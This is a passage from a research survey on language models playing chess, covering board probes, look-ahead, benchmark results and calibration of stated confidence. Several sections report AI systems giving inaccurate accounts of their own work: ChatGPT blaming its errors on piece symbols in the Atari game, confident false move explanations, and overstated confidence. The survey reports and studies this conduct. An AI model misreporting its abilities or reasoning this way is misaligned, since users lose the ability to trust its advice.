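| No edit | 41.0% |
| First | 7.7% |
| Third | 47.6% |
| Fifth | 85.5% |
| Seventh | 56.8% |
| Eighth (last) | 42.5% |

Editing the last layer made almost no difference, presumably because the network has finished using the board by then, although a probe can still read it. So Balogh and Jelasity's result does not show that their models ignored the board in earlier layers, but it does show that a network can make a move even when a probe can read a board from it that rules the move out. This may happen partly because the network works out the board late. In Karvonen's 16-layer model, the board became fully accurate only around layer 12, which left few layers for choosing a move.

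A network may also use its board for one task but not another. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello networks on small sets of games in which each board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. They then compared the networks' predictions for pairs of games that had reached the same board. A network that relied on the board would give both games the same label every time. A transformer already trained on Othello did so in 70% of cases, and one with no earlier Othello training did so in 71%. This suggests that a board learned for predicting moves may not be available for other tasks, such as judging who is winning.

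### Look-ahead in Leela's network

In the early-queen position, even a model that represents the board correctly has to account for White's reply, Qxf7, to reject Nf6. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Leela's network can take future moves into account without the search program that normally runs alongside it.

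The researchers selected difficult puzzles with a single best line of play and ran the network on both the original position and an altered version. They copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much the network's choice of move changed. Copying made little difference for most squares, but it had an unusually large effect for the squares where later moves of the solution would land, so the network was using information about those moves to choose the first one. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), reports signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though this varied greatly between positions.

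Leela's network differs from a language model in two ways that make look-ahead easier to learn. It receives each square of the board as a separate input, so it does not have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves. It also learned from games against itself, where training favoured moves that led to wins, whether or not people would play them. Training on human games rewards look-ahead less when a familiar move is easy to predict. Jenner and colleagues say they cannot draw immediate conclusions about language models from their results, but the results show that a network can learn some look-ahead without a separate search program.

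Even then, look-ahead may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analysis on puzzles that Leela's network had "forgotten", to see whether look-ahead had failed or had worked but been overridden. Its subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", summarizes the finding. The priors are preferences that the network learned from Leela's own games, not from human play, but a language model's habits could conceivably override a correct calculation in the same way.

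### General language models

A search found no study that probed the activations of a general chatbot while it played chess, although one may exist. A related study, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. This suggests that such models can learn a board when they train on enough games, but not that a chatbot has learned one from its ordinary mix of text.

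Other methods work without access to the activations. *Tracking World States with Language Models* compares the legal moves in a model's predicted position with those in the true position. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* shows that a prompt can test how well a model tracks the position. In UCI notation, for example, a researcher can add "f3" to the end of a list of moves and see whether the model completes the move with a square that the piece on f3 can reach.

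Some of the chatbot results from earlier sections fit one explanation better than the other. When Wu and colleagues swapped the knights and bishops, GPT-4 described the starting board correctly but failed to use it. Llama 4 Maverick mentioned a pawn on d7 when there was none, which looks more like an error in the model's internal board. But a model's written explanation may not match the information that determined its move.

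Researchers could test the two explanations on an open model, whose activations they can read and change. They would collect positions in which the model suggests a familiar losing move, then use a probe to read the board from its middle layers. If the probe puts the decisive piece on the wrong square, and correcting the activations makes the model choose a sound move, the error was in the model's representation of the board. If the piece is already on the right square, the error is in how the model chooses its move.

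## What language models do in whole games

Most of the evidence so far comes from single positions. In a whole game, a model has to find dozens of acceptable moves in a row, and one bad move can lose the game. Whole games therefore better show how a model performs in practice, but they make it harder to tell why the model went wrong.

### Games against a random opponent

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 language models against a program that plays random legal moves. Each model played 30 games as Black. Each of its moves began a new conversation with no record of earlier moves. The model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or play a move in UCI notation. It lost if it made three invalid attempts within one conversation turn or used ten turns without moving. Games unfinished after 100 moves by each side counted as draws.

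| How the game ended | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Model failed to follow the instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Random opponent gave checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |

The averages cover 15 reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, and 29 other models. The averages exclude more than ten models that lost every game.

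The 71.9% covers more than illegal moves, because a model could also lose this way by choosing an action that doesn't exist or by repeatedly asking for the board. It could request the legal moves at any time, so many of these losses probably come from trouble with the procedure rather than ignorance of the rules.

When the other models got through a game without such an error, they nearly always drew. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games and won 3.3%, and its games lasted 195 half-moves on average, close to the limit of 200. A random player leaves pieces where anyone can take them, so a competent opponent is soon far ahead. But to win, the model has to work towards checkmate in positions that almost certainly appear in no recorded game, where it has no standard move to repeat. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, won all 30 games at medium reasoning effort, in about 20 moves each.

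Kolasani and colleagues also scored individual moves for a few models. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason before answering, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. The small reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium. Even at the 4.2% rate, if blunders occurred independently, the model would make at least one in its first 40 moves in 82% of games. A good opponent would take advantage of these blunders, though a random one rarely does.

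The researchers then matched the best models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. At low reasoning effort, o3 reached an estimated Elo rating of 758, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com user. It scored 71.9% against a version rated 750 and 3.0% against one rated 1375. A player rated 758 should score only about 50% against the 750 version, so o3 must have dropped more points against the weaker versions than expected for its rating. Kolasani and colleagues counted technical failures such as timeouts in these results, which may partly explain this.

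These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate ratings above 2000 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their estimates use a different rating pool, but that can't explain the whole gap between the newer models and the older ones.

### The same game in a different format

Kolasani and colleagues changed the setup for two reasoning models and again ran 30 games against the random player for each version. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

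| Setup | Grok 3 Mini, low effort | o4-mini, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |

With only 30 games per cell, differences of less than about ten points could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for o4-mini's improvement of almost 22 points when it was given the board in FEN. FEN adds the castling rights and any en passant square, but these seldom decide a game against a random opponent. The model apparently had the chess ability to win more often but could not always use it when the board was drawn with chess symbols.

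Compared with the FEN version, removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score by 27 points and o4-mini's by only eight. So the standard test makes some models look better at following the rules than they are.

### Kaggle Game Arena

In August 2025, Google launched a public series of contests between language models on Kaggle, its website for data-science competitions. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that fixed tests make it hard to know whether a model solves a problem or remembers the answer. A game against a live opponent should be harder to memorise.

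The first event was a knockout on 5–7 August. According to *2025 Kaggle Game Arena Chess Exhibition Tournament*, a discussion thread on Chess.com, the eight players were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3, o4-mini, Claude 4 Opus, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. A knockout produces too few games for a reliable ranking, so Google based the permanent ranking on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. Results can still depend on more than the quality of the moves, because language models have made illegal moves and resigned for absurd reasons, as Chess.com noted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*

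Memory still helps models in the opening of a live game, because every normal game starts from the most familiar position in chess. Kaggle has reportedly added a variant called Chess Openings, in which games start from popular two-move openings, because models kept returning to a few memorised lines such as the Sicilian Defence. A search found no Kaggle page confirming this, nor did it find the current standings, the rating formula or the penalty for illegal moves. The reported reason is plausible, since models also opened almost every game with the Sicilian in the tournament that The Spectator described.

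A model that plays only a few openings may know others. Suppose that, after 1. e4, it gives the Sicilian a 40% probability and 1...e5 a 35% probability. If the program always plays the most likely move, it will choose the Sicilian every time, although the model favours it only slightly. Starting games from other popular openings would show whether the model knows those too, but it would reveal little about unfamiliar positions, because recorded games contain plenty of examples of any popular opening.

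### An old model that outplayed newer ones

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text rather than holding a conversation. Slatton (2023), a programmer who posted his experiments online, estimated its strength at about 1800 Elo. The model beat a version of Stockfish rated 1700, lost to one rated 2000, and never produced an illegal move. Slatton had previously failed to get GPT-4 to play decent chess, although GPT-4 was more capable in most other respects. Even with descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one half-move ahead.

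The result surprised people who worked with these systems. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, observed that until that week, only machine-learning models designed for games were good at chess. This model played at the level of a good club player through text prediction alone, continuing a list of moves without first writing any analysis.

The pattern was the same more than a year later, when the blogger Dynomight matched language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that the results were poor except for those of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which were a surprise. The test covered 13 models, according to a forum post by rauno (*rauno s shortform*).

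A chess engine is unlikely to fully explain how well OpenAI's model played, although some of Dynomight's readers suspected that OpenAI was secretly passing the moves to one. Karvonen's small network, which had no engine, learned from PGN text alone to score about 70% against Stockfish's weakest level. A much larger model trained on similar text could plausibly play better.

Training data offers a better explanation. In a blog post summarising the debate, the software developer Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper, according to which GPT-4's training text included chess games in PGN format, all by players rated 1800 or higher. He thinks this explains why no other company's models had played chess well by then. But OpenAI was describing GPT-4, and nobody outside the company knows whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on the same games. GPT-4 also played badly in Slatton's tests, so training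 on these games was not enough to make a model play well.

The remaining possible cause is the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. This training seems more likely to make a model's chess skill harder to reach than to destroy it. In a reply to a reader, Dynomight interprets a post by an OpenAI employee as meaning that about 100 training examples raised the chat version of GPT-3.5 to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. That is far too few to teach chess from scratch, but it could be enough to teach a model which of its existing abilities to use.

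Dynomight's second post provides more direct evidence, because only the prompt changed. Willison reports that two changes brought GPT-4o almost to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The new prompt included three examples of a game record and the expected reply, and it had the model repeat all the moves played so far before adding its own. The training data and chat training were the same as before, so poor prompts must have kept GPT-4o from using much of its ability.

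Repeating the moves could help for two reasons. First, a question in a chat does not look much like a game record, but once the model has written out the moves, its next prediction follows the kind of text found in chess databases, so the patterns it learned from game records apply. Second, repetition gives the network another chance to process each move, which may help it build a more accurate internal representation of the board. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the model repeat the moves as sentences, such as "White moves a knight to f3". If that helps as much as repeating the PGN, the extra processing probably matters more than the resemblance to training text.

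Kolasani and colleagues caution that earlier reports of surprising chess skill often rely on few models and idealised prompts. This is a fair objection to calling a model good at chess based only on its results with the best prompt, but it does not undermine the finding about prompts, which their own paper, *LLM CHESS*, supports with its scores for o4-mini.

By 2026, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct no longer stands out, because newer models from Google and OpenAI play well when they can reason first. Why the old model was so far ahead of its successors remains partly a guess, because OpenAI has not published the training details needed for a complete answer. When a chatbot suggests a bad move, the cause may be how the question was asked as well as the position.

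### Magnus Carlsen against ChatGPT

In July 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, posted screenshots of a game he had played against ChatGPT while travelling. *Magnus Carlsen, world's number one chess player, defeats ChatGPT in chess match* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he won in 53 moves without losing a piece. ChatGPT lost all its pawns and resigned. Carlsen told it that it had "played really well in the opening" but "failed to follow it up correctly", according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Loses in a Game of Chess Against Magnus Carlsen*.

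A sound opening followed by a collapse is what one would expect from a model that relies on familiar moves, but also from almost anyone who plays Carlsen. An amateur who has studied a few openings can play good moves from memory for a while, and will then lose to him even without a habit of playing familiar moves that don't fit the position. Carlsen's comment is also a friendly remark after a casual game, not an analysis of the moves.

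A search did not find the full list of moves, which would be needed to tell where the game turned. ChessTV's *Magnus Carlsen vs ChatGPT* mentions that ChatGPT praised Carlsen's Philidor Defence (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6) and a later knight check on f3. Both are moves by Black, so ChatGPT presumably had White. The name of the opening comes from ChatGPT, whose judgement was not reliable. News.ru's *Магнус Карлсен разгромил ChatGPT в шахматы* reports that when Carlsen asked it to estimate his rating, it suggested 1800 to 2000, although his actual rating was 2839.

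A well-known trap in the Philidor Defence shows what to look for, although nothing suggests that it occurred in this game. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bc4 Bg4 4. Nc3 g6, White can play 5. Nxe5, which lets Black's bishop take the queen. If it does, White checkmates with 6. Bxf7+ Ke7 7. Nd5. If Black's pawn takes the knight instead, White's queen takes the bishop on g4, and White is a pawn ahead.

If Black plays 4...Nc6 instead of 4...g6, the same 5. Nxe5 loses a knight for a pawn, because Black's knight recaptures on e5 and protects the bishop on g4 from there. A model that played 5. Nxe5 would be copying a famous idea in a position where it fails.

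One could search the moves of Carlsen's game for ChatGPT's first move that an engine rejects but players often choose in similar positions. That move would be a good candidate for one played out of habit. It would not show whether ChatGPT had lost track of a piece or had tracked the position correctly and still played the usual move, and one game is too few to establish how often either happens.

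Other publicised failures are even weaker evidence. In an advertisement from October 2026, the footballer Lionel Messi asks ChatGPT for a chess opening and gets 1. e4 a6 2. d4 c6, a slow setup for Black, on a board where Black's king and queen have swapped places. The Italian news agency AGI notes in *Messi ha chiesto a ChatGPT di insegnargli gli scacchi* (2026) that nobody can establish whether the AI system or the video's producers misplaced the pieces.

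### Why later moves are worse

If a model plays the first ten moves well and the next twenty badly, unfamiliar positions are the most obvious of several possible explanations, because several other things also change as the game goes on.

A model that receives a list of moves has to track the pieces through a longer list as the game goes on, and each extra move is another chance to get a piece's location wrong. The decisions also become harder, because fewer moves are safe than in the opening. After a mistake, the model has to defend a worse position, often against threats it would not otherwise have faced.

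If chatbots match the quality of the earlier moves in a game, as Karvonen's network seemed to do, one mistake may make later mistakes more likely.

The definition of a blunder can also distort the comparison. *LLM CHESS* defines a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. A player whose chance has already fallen to 25% cannot blunder, however badly they play. The model's blunder rate could therefore fall after it has ruined its position, even if its moves do not improve.

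*LLM CHESS* gives models only the current board, so a long record of moves cannot explain why their later moves are worse. When Kolasani and colleagues added the earlier moves to the prompt, o4-mini's blunder rate fell by 9.6 percentage points. The longer record apparently did no harm in this test, but the model could still look at the board, so it did not have to work out the position from the moves.

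For models that receive only PGN, researchers could adapt the route test by Vafa and colleagues and compare a short and a long route to the same position:

```
Four moves by each side
1. e4 e6 2. d4 d5 3. exd5 exd5 4. Nf3 Nf6

Six moves by each side
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nf6 3. Nxe5 d6 4. Nf3 Nxe4 5. d3 Nf6 6. d4 d5
```

Both sequences consist of ordinary moves and reach the same position, with White to play and the same castling rights. If models consistently chose worse moves after the longer sequence across many such pairs, that would suggest that the length of the record is part of the problem. If move quality stayed the same, researchers could test whether familiarity still makes a difference by comparing early and late positions that an engine rates as level and that have a similar number of good moves.

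## Why the suggestions sound certain

A chatbot's moves often get worse when a game reaches unfamiliar positions, but its explanations don't necessarily sound less sure. A user who can't judge the move has only the wording to go by, so it matters whether more confident wording goes with better moves.

### Move probability, stated confidence and tone

Move probability is the probability the model assigns to a move as the next text. Stated confidence is the answer it gives when someone asks how sure it is. Tone is how it words its advice. These three can indicate different levels of certainty, as in this invented example.

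In the early-queen position, after 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4, a model gives Nf6 a probability of 48% and g6 40%. The program plays the most likely move, so the user reads that Nf6 develops a piece, gains time by attacking the queen and gives Black a comfortable game. When the user asks how sure it is, the model answers 95%. White then plays Qxf7, which is checkmate. The move g6 would have stopped the mate and was almost as likely as Nf6, but neither the explanation nor the 95% showed this.

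If the program instead drew moves at random, the same user might ask again and get g6, praised just as warmly. Once the model has written a move, it continues the text from there, and recommendations are usually followed by reasons in their favour.

However, a low move probability does not always mean that the move is doubtful. At the start of a game, a model might give 1. e4 a probability of only 45% because 1. d4 is also popular, and it could still reasonably assign a 99% probability to 1. e4 being sound.

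In harder positions, language models often rank the right move near the top but not first. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B rank every legal move in 50 endgame puzzles. Given only the board, it ranked the solution first in 16% to 18% of puzzles and among its top three in 36% to 42%. An answer that names a single move doesn't show how the model ranked the others.

### Calibration and the Brier score

If a model's stated confidence is calibrated, the moves it rates as 80% certain are right about 80% of the time. Checking this requires a definition of "right", such as being legal or losing less than 50 centipawns. High confidence may be justified if "right" means legal but not if it means good.

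The Brier score measures the error in each forecast. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the move was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose a model recommends two moves, and only one is right:

```
States 90% twice: [(0.9 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)²] / 2 = 0.41
States 50% twice: [(0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)²] / 2 = 0.25
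```

The moves are the same in both cases, but the overconfident answers score worse. More generally, if a move has a true chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This score is lowest when q equals p, so a model does best when the probabilities it gives match the real ones. The score also penalises a model that is calibrated on average but wrong in every rare exception, like the merged model in the theory section, although a few exceptions barely change the average score.

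### Whether models notice bad moves

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that language models tended to overstate their confidence when asked for it, and some recent models still do. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, cites ConfidenceBench, a 2026 benchmark that uses the Brier score to compare 15 models. Five models from three companies scored worse than a calibrated baseline that guesses at random, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Joshi also cites Kim and Kang, who showed that stated confidence depends heavily on how the model is asked for it.

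A chess engine can identify bad moves, so researchers can test whether a model's comments distinguish them from good ones. Hebbar and colleagues ran this test on 265 of the moves they had models explain. The engine estimated that 41 of these moves lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points and that the other 224 were sound.

Without chess tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, which is about the right number, but only five of them were among the 41 bad ones. Picking 39 moves at random would have caught six on average. Claude Opus 4.7 criticised 40 moves and caught nine bad ones. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, caught 27 but also criticised 64 sound moves.

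Most of the bad moves probably looked natural to people. Hebbar and colleagues chose many of their positions because Maia-2, a program that models human play, predicted that players rated about 2000 would make a mistake there, and they included that mistake among the moves to explain. The task may have made the models less critical, since asking for an explanation of a move implies that there is a good reason for it. A chatbot explaining its own suggestion is doing much the same task.

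### The hidden royal piece

In his own experiment, Joshi asked a model for its confidence while it was playing. He used Regent Chess, a variant he designed, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. The king is royal at first, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly make another piece royal instead. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. The software recorded which piece actually was, so Joshi could check these probabilities after the game.

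His main model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google. It captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and it was right about none of the 22 in the first batch of games and one of the 40 in the second. Its Brier score for captures was 0.1445. Giving every remaining enemy piece the same probability would have scored better, at 0.0203.

Joshi also tested other models on a smaller scale:

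| Model | Captures at 50% confidence or more | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 (1.6%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 (14.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 (29.2%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, larger token limit | 10 | 4 (40.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 (50.0%) |

The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not establish that the model is overconfident. If its stated confidence was only slightly above 50%, being right half the time would be close to calibrated, and eight captures are too few to tell whether it was overconfident.

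The Flash-Lite result is striking, but it is limited evidence about chess advice. It comes from a single author and mainly from one model, which ConfidenceBench also found to be the worst calibrated of the 15 models it tested. The model was estimating where a hidden piece was, not how good its own move was. In ordinary chess nothing is hidden, and a model could in principle work out whether a move is good.

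Looking only at captures also biases the sample. A player can capture only what the opponent leaves exposed, and Joshi notes that such pieces are less likely to be royal. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because the model's probabilities were also worse than an even spread when he scored them on every turn after royal status could move. None of the prediction methods he tried reliably beat an even spread against this opponent, so a well-calibrated model's confidence would have been low nearly all the time.

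The game results would not have revealed the problem. In one game, the model gave one piece a 70% chance of being royal, another 20%, and a third 0%. It then captured the third piece for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was the royal one.

### ChatGPT against an Atari

Chatbots' answers about how well they play can be just as unreliable. In June 2025, Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, described on LinkedIn how ChatGPT had offered to play *Video Chess*, a 1979 game for the Atari 2600 console. According to Caruso, it offered to see how quickly it could beat a program that looks only one or two moves ahead.

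ChatGPT lost at the beginner level. By Caruso's account, it confused rooks with bishops, missed simple pawn attacks and repeatedly lost track of where the pieces were. Its replies attributed the errors to the Atari's abstract piece symbols, but it did no better when he switched to standard notation. He spent 90 minutes correcting its errors about the board position and steering it away from terrible moves. Its replies during that time included promises to improve if they started again.

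This is one person's account of an informal game in which he often intervened, so it is poor evidence of how strong ChatGPT was, but better evidence about its prediction. An old console with a tiny processor sounds like an easy opponent, and people have written a lot about modern computers beating old ones. ChatGPT could have produced a confident forecast from such text without any information about its own ability to follow a game. It also misjudged playing strength in Carlsen's game, where it underestimated his rating by more than 800 points.

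### Where the tone may come from

Models probably pick up some of their certainty from the chess writing they learn from. Annotators usually work after the game, when they know the result and have had time to analyse the position, often with an engine. Books such as Irving Chernev's *Logical Chess: Move by Move*, from which Hebbar and colleagues took some of their test positions, explain every move of a game. They give the annotator's conclusions but little of the hesitation and checking behind them. A model can learn to write in this confident style without doing the analysis that justified it.

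Parfenova's comparison of human and model language fits this explanation but does not confirm it. Model explanations averaged 1.54 on a measure of hedging in 50-word passages, while people talking about chess averaged 4.30. But the people were speaking, some while still solving the puzzle, and the models were writing. People may hedge more when they talk about chess than when they write annotations. A better test would compare the models' explanations with written human annotations of the same positions.

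Chat training may add to the effect. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Joshi cites a study by Leng and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, which found that reward models favour answers with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. A chatbot trained this way would learn to sound sure even when it is wrong.

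Hebbar and colleagues found a similar weakness in GCC-Eval, an automated method in which a language model grades chess commentary. They collected 264 commentaries in which at least half the checkable statements were false. GCC-Eval still gave 39.8% of them at least four out of five for relevance, although it had engine analysis and a reference commentary for comparison. GCC-Eval is not a reward model, and these scores were for relevance, not accuracy. But if the scores used in training have the same weakness, fluent false commentary will be rewarded too.

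Grading may also encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. The usual scheme gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". With a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and an admission of ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer cost one point, the same guess would earn

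0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

and the model would do better to abstain unless its chance of being right was above 50%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and lists several well-known benchmarks that grade this way.

This explains why a model answers at all better than it explains why it sounds certain. If a grader checks only the final move, adding "I am not sure about this" does not lower the model's score. A chess player has to move, so the model is right to guess when it is unsure. The problem is that it does not tell the user it is guessing.

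These causes could all operate at once, and it is unclear how much each contributes to chess advice. Joshi suggests repeating his experiment with a model that has not had this kind of chat training. Researchers could test chess advice in a similar way by giving a model the same positions before and after chat training. If the model is already overconfident before chat training, its earlier training text is a more likely source than the reward model.

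### A false explanation on its board

An example from Hebbar and colleagues shows how convincing a false explanation can be even when the move is excellent. Black, whose queen was on f4, has just given check with 47...Qh4+, and White's king has moved from h1 to g1. It is Black's turn, and capital letters are White's pieces:

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p n . . Q . . .
6  . p . p . . p k
5  . . p P . . r p
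4  P . P . . . . q
3  . N P . . . . .
2  . . . . . . B .
1  . . R . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

According to the explanation, Qh4+ is the strongest move and Black now has a huge attack "with threats like Qh2+". But Qh2+ would lose the queen, because White's king could capture it. On h2, the queen would be next to the king, and no black piece would protect it. The rook on g5 covers the g-file and the fifth rank, and the pawn on h5 can capture only on g4. The threat sounds plausible because Black's queen and rook are close to an exposed king.

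Qh4+ actually prepares a different capture, in which Black's rook on g5 takes the bishop on g2 with check. This opens the diagonal between Black's queen on h4 and White's queen on e7. White must answer the check and cannot do so by taking Black's queen, so Black captures White's queen on the next move.

Hebbar and colleagues give this as an example of an explanation that misses the point, though they call its individual claims factually defensible. They instructed their checking model to accept a claimed threat if the move was legal, even if it won nothing. Qh2+ is legal, so the explanation passed. The error rates in their study may therefore leave out many false claims of this kind.

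A reader could easily accept the explanation because its verdict is correct. Qh4+ wins, so checking the move with an engine would reveal no error. The mistake in the explanation would matter later, if the reader trusted it and played Qh2+.

### Whether the stated reason produced the move

An explanation that the model writes after the move cannot have caused the move, even if it is true. But the same information inside the network may have influenced both.

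Parfenova tested whether explanations contain information specific to the chosen move. GPT-4.1-mini gave a move and an explanation for each of 200 endgame puzzles. About half of its moves were legal, and 8% matched the solution. Parfenova then removed mentions of the move from the explanations and asked models to infer the move from the board and the remaining text.

When GPT-4.1-mini did this itself, it recovered its original move in 38% to 40% of cases and named the correct solution in only 6% to 9%. The explanations may reflect its choices, or GPT-4.1-mini may tend to choose the same move again when it sees the same board. Separating these possibilities requires knowing how often it would name that move without an explanation, but Parfenova ran this control only with other models.

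In those models, the explanations helped little. On 50 puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B recovered the original move in 4.7% of cases from the board alone and in 7.3% when it also had the explanation with the move masked, a difference that could be due to chance. It succeeded in 68.0% of cases when the move was left in the text, so the explanations mostly identified the move by naming it.

Explanations that used chess terms did not reliably come with correct moves either. In rook endings, GPT-4.1-mini found the solution in 9.2% of cases when its explanation mentioned an idea typical of such endings and in 14.3% when it did not. The samples are too small to show that such terms make the move worse.

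Text that comes before a move can affect a model's choice, even if the text is irrelevant. In one set of tests, Qwen2.5-32B ranked the solution among its top three moves 42% of the time when given only the board, and 26% of the time after it read a short explanation from a different puzzle. A confident but wrong remark earlier in a conversation could mislead a model in a similar way. But models do not always follow their written reasoning. In the atomic chess experiment, they sometimes worked out correctly that a move failed and then played it.

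An explanation written after the move is chosen can still be useful if it rests on real analysis. One of the input templates that Bhaskar and colleagues use gives the model the best move in advance, along with lines of play and an estimated chance of winning, so the model does not have to invent reasons.

### Confidence in familiar and unfamiliar positions

Little chess research measures confidence in language models. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of closely related publications from 2023 to 2026, counting a preprint and its published version as one. Ten groups examined metacognition, meaning how a player or program judges its own confidence, errors or need to think longer. Eight of those ten involved human players.

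| What the research examined | Human players (38 groups) | Language models (28 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 8 | 3 |
| Calibration, risk or uncertainty | 8 | 2 |
| Legal moves and consistent positions | 1 | 18 |

A group that studied both people and language models can appear in both columns. The counts also depend on how Ciancarini and Pareschi classified each publication, since no second person independently classified them all. Even so, a few disputed cases could not explain the gap between 18 and 2.

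Their counts do not show whether either group compared stated confidence in familiar and unfamiliar positions. In the main studies of familiarity and confidence, Pleiss and colleagues varied how familiar the positions were but asked only for a move and a short explanation, while Joshi asked for probabilities but did not compare familiar positions with unfamiliar ones. Joshi cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models predicted fairly well whether they knew an answer but became less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. The same may happen in chess.

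The positions from Pleiss and colleagues would make a good test of calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 gave legal moves in 97.8% of the familiar positions and 83.0% of those reached by random play. If it had stated 95% confidence that each move was legal, it would have been slightly too cautious in familiar positions and overconfident by 12 percentage points after random play. Averaged over both sets, its confidence would have been only 4.6 points too high, so researchers would need to report calibration separately for each set. They would also need to ask about the quality of the move as well as its legality.

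## Experiments that change how the move is chosen

Researchers can rarely tell from a bad move alone why the model chose it. The model may have misread the board, broken a rule, overlooked a reply or repeated a familiar move. Researchers can narrow this down by supplying one thing the model might lack, such as a list of legal moves, and measuring whether its choices improve. If they do, the lack of that information was part of the problem. But most of these aids supply several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

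### Supplying the legal moves

The cleanest comparison comes from games in which Kolasani and colleagues had models play an opponent that moved at random. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score by 27 points, so working out which moves are legal was a large part of its trouble. The eight-point drop for o4-mini is small enough to be chance.

Models can choose illegal moves even when they are given a list of the legal ones. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of planning and social reasoning, gave models the complete list on every turn. Some still lost chess games through illegal moves, although none lost a game of tic-tac-toe that way.

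A list of legal moves also does not help a model choose among them. In the early-queen position, Black's list includes both Nf6, which allows checkmate, and g6, which prevents it.

The list of legal moves matters during training too. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) rewarded general language models for good moves in chess puzzles. Without the list in the prompt, the models learned nothing useful. Training also worked much better with standard notation (Qg7) than with UCI notation (g6g7). The researchers suspect this is because the models had seen standard notation more often in their earlier training text.

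Another possible explanation is that the list contains some chess analysis, because standard notation marks captures with "x", checks with "+" and checkmates with "#". One of the prompts lists "Qg7#" among White's moves, which reveals the solution to anyone who knows the symbol. The trained model chose this move after writing that Black's king was in the centre, when it was in the corner. The marks only show a move's immediate effect, so no mark in Black's list for the early-queen position shows that Nf6 allows mate on the next move.

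### A program that rejects bad moves

A verifier, an outside program that checks the model's answer, can supply what the list leaves out. Tang tested this on the 600 checkmate-puzzle positions described in the section on chess-only models, giving the model up to ten tries per position. The verifier checked whether each move was legal and used Stockfish to check whether it brought checkmate closer. If a move failed, the program gave the reason and listed the legal moves.

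For comparison, Tang also gave each model ten tries with no feedback and counted a position as solved if any answer was right. Each cell below shows the share of positions where the model found the best move, followed by the share where it produced at least one legal move.

| Model | One try | Ten tries, no feedback | Up to ten tries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | 1.2% / 19.3% | 2.0% / 50.8% | 21.2% / 95.3% |
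| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.7% / 5.5% | 3.8% / 51.5% | 12.1% / 81.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 27.9% / 83.7% | 58.7% / 99.5% | 33.8% / 98.3% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 21.3% / 76.3% | 38.0% / 94.8% | 29.6% / 97.3% |

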